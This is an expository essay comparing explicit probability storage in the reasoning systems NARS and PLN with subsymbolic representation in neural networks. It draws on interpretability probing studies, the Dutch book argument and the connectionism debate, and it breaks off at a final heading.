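# Explicit probabilities and subsymbolic representation: where minds and AI systems keep their numbers

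## What it means for a mind or machine to hold a number

People and AI systems both treat some events as more likely than others and some outcomes as better than others. Explaining how they do this requires locating the quantities involved, and researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about where they are. Some think that an intelligent system keeps explicit numbers alongside the statements it believes. Others think that the numbers inside a mind have no such connection to statements, or that no number exists until somebody asks for one. The question of whether all ravens are black illustrates these options.

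One kind of system stores the sentence "all ravens are black" with 0.9 next to it, and answers by looking the number up. The reasoning programs NARS and PLN work roughly like this. Another kind, a network, converts the question to a string of numbers, passes them through millions of connections whose strengths came from training, and outputs the words "almost certainly". No single connection represents ravens. Richard Loosemore defends this arrangement with his own raven example. A third kind might store nothing about the colour of ravens in general and instead recall or imagine cases. If nine out of ten imagined populations contain only black ravens, it answers "nine in ten", a figure it did not have before it was asked. A fourth kind might only compare. It would sooner bet on the statement than on a coin landing heads, and sooner bet on tomorrow's sunrise than on the statement, without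 assigning a number to any of them.

All four could give the same reply, so the reply alone is poor evidence of what produced it. Even the stored 0.9 is ambiguous. It could mean that the system is fairly confident that every raven is black, or that nine in ten ravens are black, in which case the answer to the question is no.

A *symbol* is an internal item that stands for something, as the numeral 2 stands for the number two. *Subsymbolic* describes parts below that level, which have no everyday meaning individually, such as the *weights* of a neural network (the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units). *Grounding* is whatever makes an internal item about ravens rather than about crows or nothing. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two ideas in many philosophical theories of grounding: an inner state may be about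 ravens because of the information it carries (it becomes active when ravens are around) or because of its use (it drives behaviour directed at ravens). *Transparency* is the degree to which people can find out what a system believes and values, and why it acts as it does. A memory full of sentences with numbers beside them looks transparent and a neural network does not, but both impressions need checking.

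### Probability and value

A probability measures how likely something is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a value measures how good it is for whoever is choosing. Philosophers call a person's own probability for a statement a *credence* and the numerical counterpart of desire a *utility*. Unlike probability, desire has no obvious absolute scale, as Chalmers notes, so utility may be no more than a ranking of outcomes.

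Confusing a probability with a value can be dangerous. A system that gives an earthquake a high probability is forecasting one, while a system that gives it a high value has it as a goal. An observer who finds only that the concept "earthquake" is active inside the machine cannot tell which. In Chalmers's example, even a thermostat has crude versions of both states, one registering that the room is at 60 degrees and the other setting a target of 70.

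The standard theory of choice multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Suppose a walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.3, that a soaking would reduce her comfort by 10 units, and that carrying an umbrella would reduce it by 2. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so she takes it. A walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and would lose 5 units from a soaking has the same expected loss and makes the same choice. So does a walker who has neither number and takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey. Whether a mind holds explicit probabilities is therefore a separate question from whether it holds explicit values for outcomes. A brain might represent how likely rain is without having a number for how bad it is to get wet.

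### Uncertainty in rules and in networks

In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) asks what it takes for a machine itself to be unsure, rather than just to have inconclusive data. People can have inconclusive evidence without being unsure. For example, someone whose evidence leaves open whether intelligent aliens exist may still be completely sure that they do.

Rosa starts with symbolic systems, which apply stated rules to stored formulas. Such a system can hold the pair (p, 0.9), where p is a statement and 0.9 is the system's probability for it. If it also holds (q, 0.8) and its model treats p and q as independent, it can multiply the two probabilities to get 0.72 for "p and q". Rosa calls the system explicitly uncertain about the conjunction once it has produced the pair (p and q, 0.72), and implicitly uncertain before then, because it already had what it needed to derive that pair.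 The implicit commitment to 0.72 depends on both the stored numbers and the rules. Without the independence assumption, the laws of probability would allow any value from 0.7 to 0.8, and with a faulty rule for conjunctions, the system would be implicitly committed to some other figure.

Symbolic uncertainty does not have to involve numbers. A program can store the bare comparison that p is more probable than q, or it can store an open question. Rosa imagines a pupil, Maria, who knows that there are eight planets but cannot yet name any of them. She is uncertain which is the largest, but she can have no probability for "Jupiter is the largest" because she has no concept of Jupiter. Similarly, a program that searches its knowledge base, finds no answer and stores the question represents uncertainty without a probability.

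Connectionist systems, or neural networks, store information differently. Rosa compares two programs that diagnose flu. The symbolic one contains a rule that a patient with a fever, a cough, a headache and so on has flu. In the network, a pattern of activity at the input encodes the symptoms, and the weights turn it into an output pattern that stands for flu. The generalisation is true of the network as a whole, though no formula in it expresses the generalisation and no set of formulas entails it. Rosa calls this information implicit too, but in a looser sense than before. A person can calculate 0.72 from the two stored pairs and the multiplication rule, but has to run the network on patients or study its workings to find out what it has implicitly learned about flu.

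A network of this kind could be unsure whether all ravens are black. Rosa's example is a generalisation of the same form, "all bears are mammals". A half-trained network labels some bears as mammals and leaves others unclassified. It is then uncertain about the generalisation in what Rosa calls a *distributive* way, through its weights and thresholds together rather than through any single number. If it labelled even one bear a non-mammal, it would be treating the generalisation as false, not as uncertain. A network with one output unit that can only be 1 or 0 has to classify every bear one way or the other, so this kind of uncertainty requires a third output value, such as 0.5, or a second output unit.

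Networks can also produce probabilities at particular places, which Rosa calls *point-wise* uncertainty. An animal classifier might output 0.2 at the unit for bears and 0.1 at the unit for zebras. These look much like the explicit probabilities of a symbolic program, and Rosa's main condition applies to both: the number has to function as a measure of uncertainty in the system around it. A program that stores (p, 0.9) should return 0.1 when asked about not-p. If it returned 1, the 0.9 would not be functioning as a probability.

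Systems that apply a threshold to their probabilities are hard to classify. Suppose a network gives a statement a probability of 0.85, and the surrounding program treats anything above 0.8 as simply true. Or suppose a symbolic program stores 0.96 for a statement and asserts it without a hedge because its cut-off is 0.95. Rosa prefers to say that such a system as a whole is not uncertain, since it reasons and acts as if it were sure, though one could also say that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty. He admits that, on his view, nobody can fault the system for disregarding its doubts. Against the other view, he describes a machine with two component networks, one sure and one unsure, whose program always follows the sure one. It seems wrong to call that machine uncertain, so anyone who thinks a system inherits the doubts of its parts has to explain why this one does not.

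Rosa's verdict is partly a choice about how to use the word "uncertain". The 0.85 does affect the program, which would have behaved differently had the number been 0.75. But the threshold discards the difference between 0.85 and 0.99. Whether or not we call the program uncertain, finding a number in a system doesn't show how much of the number's information the rest of the system uses.

### As-if descriptions and mechanisms

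Behaviour can fit a number that the mind or machine producing it may not hold. A single choice about whether to carry an umbrella fits infinitely many combinations of a probability of rain and a value placed on staying dry. A long series of choices narrows the possibilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, summarise a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then those preferences match the maximising of expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities and one utility scale, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Economists often treat these numbers as only a summary of the choices. Keeling and Street call this the behaviourist reading and contrast it with the mentalist reading, on which probabilities and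 utilities are real inner states that cause what the person does.

The behaviourist reading yields an *as-if description*, a theory that predicts behaviour correctly without claiming that its quantities exist inside the system. A claim about *mechanism* is that they do exist there and help produce the behaviour. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, draw the same line between black-box models, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, and mechanistic models, which describe the neural processes in between. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer insists in *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) that von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of utility theory, proved only that choices which satisfy their axioms can be represented by a utility function, and did not offer the axioms as an account of how people behave.

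Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Gigerenzer proposes instead that the player uses the gaze heuristic: he looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This brings him to the ball without working out where it will land. On this account, the player does not represent the equations that describe the catch.

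The two accounts often predict nearly the same running path, so testing them requires a situation in which their predictions differ. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, created one in virtual reality, where participants chased simulated balls launched from 40 metres away in gravity that was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. A rule that relies on visual angles alone contains no value for gravity, whereas a player who predicts the landing point by assuming the Earth's gravity should run a different path when that assumption is false. The predictive model fitted the paths and timing of the 11 people whose data the researchers kept well. This is evidence that something in the catcher functions as a gravitational constant, although the sample is small and the rival models come in several versions.

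A simple theory can also be an as-if description, which fits behavior without describing the mechanism that produces it. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that computes the best way to catch a ball given noisy vision and slow reactions. When the model has time to watch the ball continuously, its runs match four of the heuristics in the literature, even though it neither observes nor represents any of the angles those heuristics use. A runner may therefore keep an angle constant without tracking it.

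Probabilities raise the same difficulty. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) points out that any sufficiently flexible system will tend to produce outputs that look probabilistic if it was trained in a world where probabilistic inference is the best way to solve problems. So good betting on ravens does not prove that a system stores the number 0.9.

### What an observer can decode and what the system uses

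Researchers usually look for a quantity inside a neural network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict that quantity from the network's internal activity. For example, to build a probe for truth, they feed the network many sentences that they know to be true or false and record one layer's activity for each sentence as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a second list of numbers, w, so that the weighted sum w·h is high for true sentences and low for false ones, and test the probe on sentences they held back. If it does well, the quantity is *decodable* from that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's rise to a series of studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, that extracted properties such as syntactic category and sentence length.

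But the researchers fit w themselves, and the network may contain nothing that reads h in the same way. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful enough decoder could classify pictures from recordings of the retina, since everything a person sees passes through it. Classifying pictures is nevertheless not what the retina is for. A quantity is *used* when the system's own later processing depends on it.

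An outside observer can sometimes read a comparison between two numbers from a language model's internal activity even when the model's answers mostly fail to reflect it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave seven small open language models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes on the models' internal activity picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Two models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named whichever number came second. Yuchi and colleagues note that they did not alter the internal activity to see what the models were relying on instead.

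Altering the activity is the more direct test. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activity. When they changed the activity for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe shows a correlation, which supports the claim that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, but that claims about what happens when the quantity changes require an intervention.

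A model can also use only part of what a probe reads from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found this with a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers split the model's activity into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-16 lists shared two features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both counts, drawn from longer lists, flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high for the probe but low for the model flipped 6%, compared with 1% for features picked at random. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the 13% and 6% became about 12% and 8.5%, so the separation is real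 but less clean than the first figures suggest.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. *Decoding the Brain* argues that decoding a category from brain activity does not show that the brain has the information in a form it can use, but that the evidence is stronger when the decoder's performance is linked to a person's behaviour.

A failed probe is even weaker evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that it does little to show that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form the probe cannot read. Yuchi and colleagues' probes partly failed on real scientific papers, where they recovered the size of numbers only to within 19%, compared with about 2% in artificial test sentences. They suspect that the model keeps numbers with different roles in different parts of its activity, so a single weighted sum cannot recover them all.

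## The case for writing probabilities beside statements

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) store numbers next to the statements they qualify, so nobody needs a probe to find them. Both systems come from research on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines that can handle problems of any kind. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, created NARS. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues began PLN in collaboration with Wang, as a version of NARS that would follow probability theory, but the two projects later diverged.

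In their 2008 book *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues treat reasoning as the framework beneath all thought, including thought that looks illogical. They can do so because they count guesses, analogies and generalisations as reasoning, as well as proofs. A system that reasons this broadly has to combine uncertain statements, so it needs to record how far to trust each one. Temple University's notes for Wang's course, *Measurements of Uncertainty*, defend using numbers for their generality rather than their accuracy. With numbers, a system can compare the evidence for any two conclusions, whatever they are about.

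### Frequency and confidence in NARS

NARS stores statements of the form "S is a kind of P", such as "ravens are a kind of black thing". A black raven is positive evidence for that statement and a white raven is negative evidence. If w is the total amount of evidence and w+ is the positive part, Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines two numbers:

frequency f = w+ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

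The system weighs its past evidence against a fixed amount of future evidence, the constant k, which is normally 1. With k = 1, confidence is the evidence the system has now as a share of what it will have after one more observation. It is 0.5 after one raven and 0.999 after 999. Observation never raises it to 1, a value Wang reserves for definitions and mathematics.

High confidence means that new evidence will hardly change the frequency, even if the frequency is far from the truth. Someone who inspected 999 ravens in an aviary that breeds white ones would have a confidence of 0.999 and a badly misleading frequency.

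Suppose that one source has seen ten ravens, nine of them black, and another has seen ten different ravens, four of them black.

| Evidence | Black ravens | Ravens seen | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Second source | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Both together | 13 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Pooling the sources lowers the support for "ravens are black" and raises the confidence. NARS can do this even if it has kept only the truth values, not the counts. It turns each confidence back into an amount of evidence, w = kc / (1 − c), adds the amounts and recalculates.

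The number 0.9 alone is not enough for this step. If the first source had seen 1,000 ravens, 900 of them black, its frequency would still be 0.9, but pooling it with four in ten would give 904 in 1,010, or about 0.90 instead of 0.65. No rule that uses only 0.9 and 0.4 can give the right answer in both cases.

The pair also makes clear what the 0.9 means, which would be ambiguous if it stood alone. In NARS, the 0.9 is a proportion of the evidence, and neither number is the probability that every raven is black.

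Wang has used this point against Bayesian reasoning for decades. A Bayesian learns by *conditioning*. When she learns E, she replaces her probability for S with the probability she previously gave S supposing E. Wang argued in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) that conditioning cannot handle revision in general, because a probability distribution alone does not record the evidence behind it. A second opinion such as "ravens are black, 0.4" may not be an event to which the distribution assigned a probability.

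But a Bayesian can store more than one number too. She can keep a distribution over the unknown proportion of black ravens, starting as though she had already seen k/2 black ravens and k/2 others. After the real observations, her probability that the next raven is black is (w+ + k/2) / (w + k). NARS uses the same formula when it has to reduce its two numbers to one for a decision. Wang calls the result *expectation* and also writes it as c(f − ½) + ½. The expectation is 0.86 for the first source and 0.64 for both together.

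Wang acknowledges the resemblance but still objects that the Bayesian assumes a true proportion for her estimates to approach, whereas a system open to any future experience cannot know that one exists. So the raven example shows that a belief needs at least two numbers, but probability theory can supply them. PLN uses probability theory in this way. OpenCog, the open-source project that hosted an earlier version, describes truth in PLN as a probability distribution over probability distributions.

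### Deduction in PLN

The simplest PLN truth value is also a pair, called strength and confidence, but the strength is meant as a probability. The strength of "ravens are black" estimates the probability that a raven is black. Unlike NARS, PLN also attaches a probability to each *term*, such as "raven". This is the chance that an object picked at random is a raven, and it depends on where one picks. Goertzel (2024) points out in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and much less probable in cosmic physics.

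The deduction rule uses these term probabilities. Let A be the birds that nest on a certain cliff, B be ravens and C be black birds. Ravens make up 80% of the cliff's birds, 90% of ravens are black, and in the whole region 20% of birds are ravens and 30% are black. What proportion of the cliff's birds are black? PLN's standard formula is:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

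Here P(C|A) means the probability that something is C given that it is A. Putting in the numbers gives:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

The fraction in the formula is the share of non-ravens that are black. In a region of 1,000 birds, 200 are ravens, and 180 of those are black. The region has 300 black birds in total, so 120 of the 800 other birds are black, or 15%. Among 100 cliff birds, 80 are ravens and 20 are not. At the same rates, 72 of the ravens and 3 of the others are black.

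This treats the cliff's ravens as typical ravens and its other birds as typical of the rest, which means assuming that being on the cliff and being black are independent among ravens, and also among non-ravens. The 0.75 depends on this assumption, because the four input probabilities alone leave the answer entirely open. If the cliff holds only 25 birds, 20 of them ravens, those could be the region's 20 ravens that are not black, and the true answer could be 0. It could also be 1.

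Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude, but replies that other probabilistic methods make similar or worse ones, and that PLN users can substitute a better assumption when they have data to support it. One alternative treats each concept as a sphere in a space of features and calculates how much the spheres overlap, which gives 0.72 for the cliff. He considers this crude too, though arguably less so.

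Wang's deduction rule, f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂), gives 0.73 and uses no term probabilities. Goertzel suspects that NARS relies on independence assumptions of its own without stating them. Wang does state one, since he allows his rules to multiply numbers only when the value of one provides no information about the other.

Goertzel also found that when term probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often reach nearly the same product of strength and confidence. For deduction, this is because both products reduce to the premises' strengths and confidences multiplied together. But equal products can come from very different strengths and confidences. From two premises with a strength of 0.1 each, NARS derives a frequency of 0.05, while PLN, under Goertzel's simplification, derives a strength of 0.01. NARS then assigns about a fifth of PLN's confidence, which makes the products equal.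 The agreement would not help a user who wanted to know how likely the conclusion is.

### How errors grow along a chain

A conclusion can become a premise for the next inference, so uncertainty accumulates. In NARS, the confidence of a deduced conclusion is c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂), which never exceeds the confidence of either premise. For example, four deductions can chain five statements ("A is a kind of B", "B is a kind of C" and so on) to link the first term to the last. If each statement has a frequency and a confidence of 0.9, the final conclusion has a frequency of 0.64 and a confidence of 0.54. That confidence has the weight of little more than one observation, compared with nine for each premise, so the next real observation could change the conclusion considerably.

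This is a useful warning for whatever part of the system acts on the conclusion. Confidence falls much faster with Wang's *induction* (generalising from cases) and *abduction* (inferring membership from shared properties). With k = 1, a single step of either kind gives a confidence of at most 0.5, however good the premises are.

PLN's formula for strengths can also amplify errors in its inputs. It is fairly stable in the cliff example, where an error of 0.1 in the proportion of ravens on the cliff changes the answer by 0.075. But suppose that ravens are 90% of the region's birds and only 20% of the cliff's. If 85% of the region's birds are black, the formula gives 0.50 for the cliff, and if 90% are, it gives 0.90. An error of 0.05 in the input therefore changes the answer by 0.40, because the formula estimates the colour of the cliff's other birds from the 10% of the region's birds that are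 not ravens. Goertzel and colleagues devote a chapter to error magnification, in which they also study whether PLN inference can become chaotic.

A system can track such errors by giving each input a range and calculating the lowest and highest possible answers. If each of the four original inputs could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the answer of 0.75 becomes a range from 0.65 to 0.84. That is almost twice as wide as each input's range, after a single step and with the independence assumption still in place. Goertzel and colleagues object that these ranges soon become too wide to be useful. The extreme values occur only if every input's error pushes the answer as far as possible in the same direction.

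Their alternative, and PLN's usual default, is the *indefinite truth value*. It consists of four numbers, L, U, b and k, and means roughly that after k more observations, the system's estimate will lie between L and U with probability b. For example, "Ravens are black, [0.8, 0.95], 0.9, 10" would mean that after ten more observations, the estimate has a 90% chance of lying between 0.8 and 0.95. The interval can be narrower than one that covers every possibility because it leaves out the unlikely extremes.

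Wang's NARS also uses an interval, but it involves no probability. If nine of ten observed ravens are black, one more raven must bring the frequency to either 9/11 or 10/11, so the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91. It doesn't show where the frequency will be after a hundred more ravens. PLN's interval can cover observations further ahead, but only by assuming something about how they will be distributed.

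### Revising one belief and tracing a conclusion

Written-out numbers let a user correct one belief without retraining the whole system. For example, a new report about ravens changes the truth value of "ravens are black", and the system can record the inferences that carry the change to other beliefs.

Temple University's *Inference Rules*, another set of notes from Wang's course, includes a short run of NARS that shows such a record. Its three inputs use the letters a, b and c, which can be read as penguins, birds and fliers. The system then receives "penguins are birds" (frequency 1.00, confidence 0.60), "birds are fliers" (1.00, 0.30) and "penguins are fliers" (0.00, 0.80). A hundred steps later, "birds are fliers" has a frequency of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.48, and the numbers of the three inputs that contributed are listed beside it.

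Anyone can redo the arithmetic. The original confidence of 0.30 corresponds to 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 of an observation, all of it positive. Penguins are a counterexample, and the induction rule gives them a weight of 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The new frequency is therefore 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.48) = 0.47.

The same run lowers "penguins are birds" from 1.00 to 0.86. NARS treats shared properties as evidence of membership, so a penguin's inability to fly counts against its being a bird. Few people would doubt that penguins are birds for this reason. The user can see from the record which inputs produced the odd conclusion, although the record does not prevent it.

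NARS also needs these records to avoid counting evidence twice. If both raven reports had come from the same ten birds, adding them together would raise confidence without any new evidence. When NARS detects that two beliefs share evidence, it keeps the one with the higher confidence instead of combining them. This prevents double counting but can discard useful evidence, because two beliefs that share a single raven may each include nine that the other lacks. Wang justifies this on the grounds that a system with limited resources cannot track the contribution of every piece of evidence. The records also cannot reveal a connection outside the system, so two encyclopaedia entries copied from one field study would look like separate sources.

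### The Dutch book argument

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, among others, used bets to argue that the numbers should follow the laws of probability. Suppose that a woman's probability for a statement is the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. She gives 0.7 to "the next raven will be black" and 0.5 to "the next raven will not be black". A bookmaker sells her both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 20p whatever colour the raven is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If her two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by buying both tickets from her instead. If her prices obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

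A related argument covers changes of belief. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Belief Revision*, a central tenet of Bayesian methodology is that a bookmaker can always make a Dutch book against people who revise their views hypothetically by some method other than conditioning. The philosopher John Norton (2011) describes the benefit without referring to bets. He writes that as long as people form and update their beliefs by the probability calculus, their judgments of evidence will not lead them into contradictions.

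Goertzel and colleagues put more weight on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed that each statement's plausibility is a single number, which fixes the plausibility of its negation. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B, and that learning equivalent information by different routes leads to the same result. He proved that any such measure is ordinary probability on a different scale. Wang can accept the theorem but reject its assumptions, because he denies that one number per statement is enough.

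Wang accepts a small part of the betting argument. He treats expectation as the price at which NARS would bet when it has to choose a side, and he requires the prices of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. He does not require all of the system's beliefs to fit one probability distribution, because NARS evaluates each statement on its own evidence.

A Dutch book can exploit that gap. Suppose a bird must be black, brown or white and NARS has no evidence about which. With a confidence of 0, the expectation of each statement is ½. If NARS bought a ticket on each colour at that price, with £1 paid for the right one, it would spend £1.50 to get a certain £1. Wang's defence is that his prices apply to a choice between one statement and its negation, and that a system with too little time and knowledge can't be expected to keep all its beliefs consistent. He claims only that NARS is better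 than its rivals under those limits.

PLN's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. It applies probability theory within each inference, but it estimates probabilities in separate contexts and does not assume that they all come from the same set of cases. Suppose three surveys find that 10% of ravens nest on the cliff, 20% of all birds are ravens, and 1% of all birds nest on the cliff. If PLN uses these figures, Bayes' rule, which it uses to reverse a conditional probability, gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 2 that a bird nesting on the cliff is a raven. No probability can exceed 1, so at least one of the surveys must be wrong.

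That example shows the best link between the Dutch book argument and explicit storage. The argument supports only coherence, and a system could place coherent bets without storing any probabilities. Writing the probabilities down lets a program detect that they conflict and a person see where, though it doesn't make them coherent.

### The cost of inference

Any two statements that share a term may produce a new conclusion, which can then combine with others. A thousand statements about ravens form almost 500,000 pairs. Goertzel and colleagues wanted PLN to handle billions of premises. They call choosing which inferences to make, and in what order, by far the most difficult part of building it. They report that the tree of possible inferences grows unacceptably fast and that the system needs rules of thumb, learned from experience, to prune it.

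PLN could in principle also use probabilities to choose each inference step, always taking the one most likely to succeed. Goertzel and colleagues judged that infeasible and used other algorithms. This weakens the view that explicit probabilities explain how such a system thinks. The stored numbers determine what follows from two premises, but a separate mechanism, which need not contain any probabilities, determines which premises the system combines. Two copies of the system with the same evidence could give different answers because they pursued different inferences.

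Wang regards this as a condition of intelligence, not a defect in his design. He designed NARS on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or time, so its answer is the best it has found so far. That is a fair reply, since people do not derive all the consequences of their beliefs either. But a truth value in NARS then summarises only the evidence that the system has had time to use, and important evidence may remain unused in its memory.

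### Both projects in 2025 and 2026

The two projects remain active and have moved closer together. In 2025, Wang published a second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, which formally defines the reasoning in NARS. That year he and Kristinn Thórisson also wrote a paper on how NARS represents concepts. Wang summarizes it in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* as showing that NARS is neither symbolic nor subsymbolic. The truth values are explicit, but a concept such as "raven" has no fixed definition. It gets its meaning from what Wang, in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, calls its experienced relations with other terms.

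Other researchers are making NARS easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a language for programming agents that reason with NARS. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) offers a benchmark for translating ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. The benchmark includes an example only if a working version of NARS gives the expected answer when run on the translation. It can test how well a program translates, but a high score would not show that NARS reasons well in general, because the benchmark leaves out examples that NARS got wrong.

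Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the older OpenCog version of PLN as no longer maintained and names two successors from TrueAGI, an organisation to which Goertzel belongs. Both are part of Hyperon, his current framework for general intelligence. TrueAGI's *Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)* describes the main successor, which labels the evidence behind each statement to prevent double counting, limits the number of inferences and considers the most confident statements first. Its stated foundations include Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. Hyperon also has its own version of NARS. Patrick Hammer, who helped write an open-source version of NARS, was editing TrueAGI's *Welcome to the PLN wiki!* in February 2026.

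By 2008 Goertzel and colleagues had used PLN to combine facts from separate biomedical abstracts and to teach a simulated character to play fetch. Current PLN examples are still mostly small reasoning problems, such as inferring who smokes. TrueAGI's *Experimental PLN for Hyperon* now also includes experiments in predicting the next piece of a text, the task developers train language models on.

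## The case for underlying numbers that mean nothing by themselves

NARS and PLN attach their numbers to statements about things people have words for, such as ravens and birds. Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that most human thought does not work with units that people have words for. A physics student who has just learned a rule applies it consciously, in words, one step at a time. In Smolensky's account, an *intuitive processor* that works differently handles almost everything else people do skilfully, such as seeing, speaking fluently or guessing how to approach a problem.

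Symbolic AI had assumed that intuition also follows rules, much like the student's but applied unconsciously. Smolensky complained that programs built on this assumption were brittle and that writing common sense down as rules seemed impractical. He admitted that his alternative was based on a hunch and expected a serious test of it to take at least ten years.

### Smolensky's level below concepts

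Each unit in the networks Smolensky had in mind holds a number, its activation. A typical unit multiplies the activation of each neighbour by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The concept "raven" is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky's central claim is that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally feasible only at the level of the units. An account that mentions only concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

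To see why, suppose that a toy network's units are either on or off, that "raven" consists of units 1, 2 and 3, and that "albino" consists of units 3, 4 and 5. The weights from the five units to an output meaning "black" are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.1. "Raven" alone contributes 1.2 to the output and "albino" alone contributes −0.4, so someone who knew only these two figures would expect an albino raven to score 0.8. Its actual score is 0.5, because unit 3 belongs to both patterns but counts only once. If the output needs 0.6 to switch on, adding the two figures would lead someone to predict that the bird is black, but the network's output stays off.

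An analyst could correct for this overlap, but a network with thousands of overlapping patterns would need so many corrections that they would amount to a description of the units.

Smolensky's units had some meaning. He cites a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to turn English verbs into their past tense. It represents "go" as a large pattern over features of sound, such as roundedness with a frontal sound before it and a back sound after it. Few people have a word for that feature, but the researchers took it from an existing theory of speech. Networks can also have *hidden units*, which lie between the input and the output, and training rather than a researcher determines what these respond to. Hidden units are therefore a better example than the sound features of numbers that correspond to nothing people have a name for.

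Smolensky also had doubts about his own approach, writing that it was "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1987) found a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore. He thought it even more worthwhile to explore Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient.

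### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

The best-known attack on connectionism, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, came out in the same year. It argued that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Its evidence was *systematicity*, the fact that people who can think one thing can also think related things. Anyone who can think that the raven chased the crow, for example, can also think that the crow chased the raven. If thoughts are symbolic structures, both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them, so a mind that can build one can build the other. A network that only associates one pattern with another could learn the first thought without the second, so association alone doesn't explain systematicity.

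Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the brain might be a network with neurons connected as connectionists describe. They argued that its thoughts could still be symbolic structures, just as the letters in a word processor depend on transistors that do not individually stand for letters. Connectionism would then describe how the brain *implements* symbols. They also saw nothing new in Smolensky's fine-grained features, because symbolic theorists had long analysed speech sounds, word meanings and visual scenes into features, and subsymbolic theories, they wrote, just "slice them thinner".

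If they are right, a brain whose individual connections mean nothing could still run something like NARS, with the statement "ravens are black" and its two numbers spread over millions of cells, so finding that the brain is a network would not be evidence against explicit probabilities.

Smolensky had anticipated the point about implementation. Networks and ordinary computers can simulate each other, so he agreed that being able to translate one into the other doesn't resolve the dispute. The dispute is over whether there is an exact program at the level of concepts for the network to implement. If there is, the network departs from that program's rules only when something goes wrong or a resource such as memory runs out. If Smolensky is right, the network only approximates the rules even when nothing has gone wrong, as with the albino raven.

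*Connectionism and the language of thought* restates the attack as a dilemma: either networks only associate unstructured items, and so cannot explain much of cognition, or they process structured ones, and so only implement a symbolic theory. The paper argues that this dilemma rests on a misunderstanding. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had often tried to represent structure, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. But it was hard to tell whether a network that handled structure did so by implementing symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that their designers or others had offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and finds it generally unclear whether any succeeded.

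### Loosemore and Yudkowsky on formulas and mechanisms

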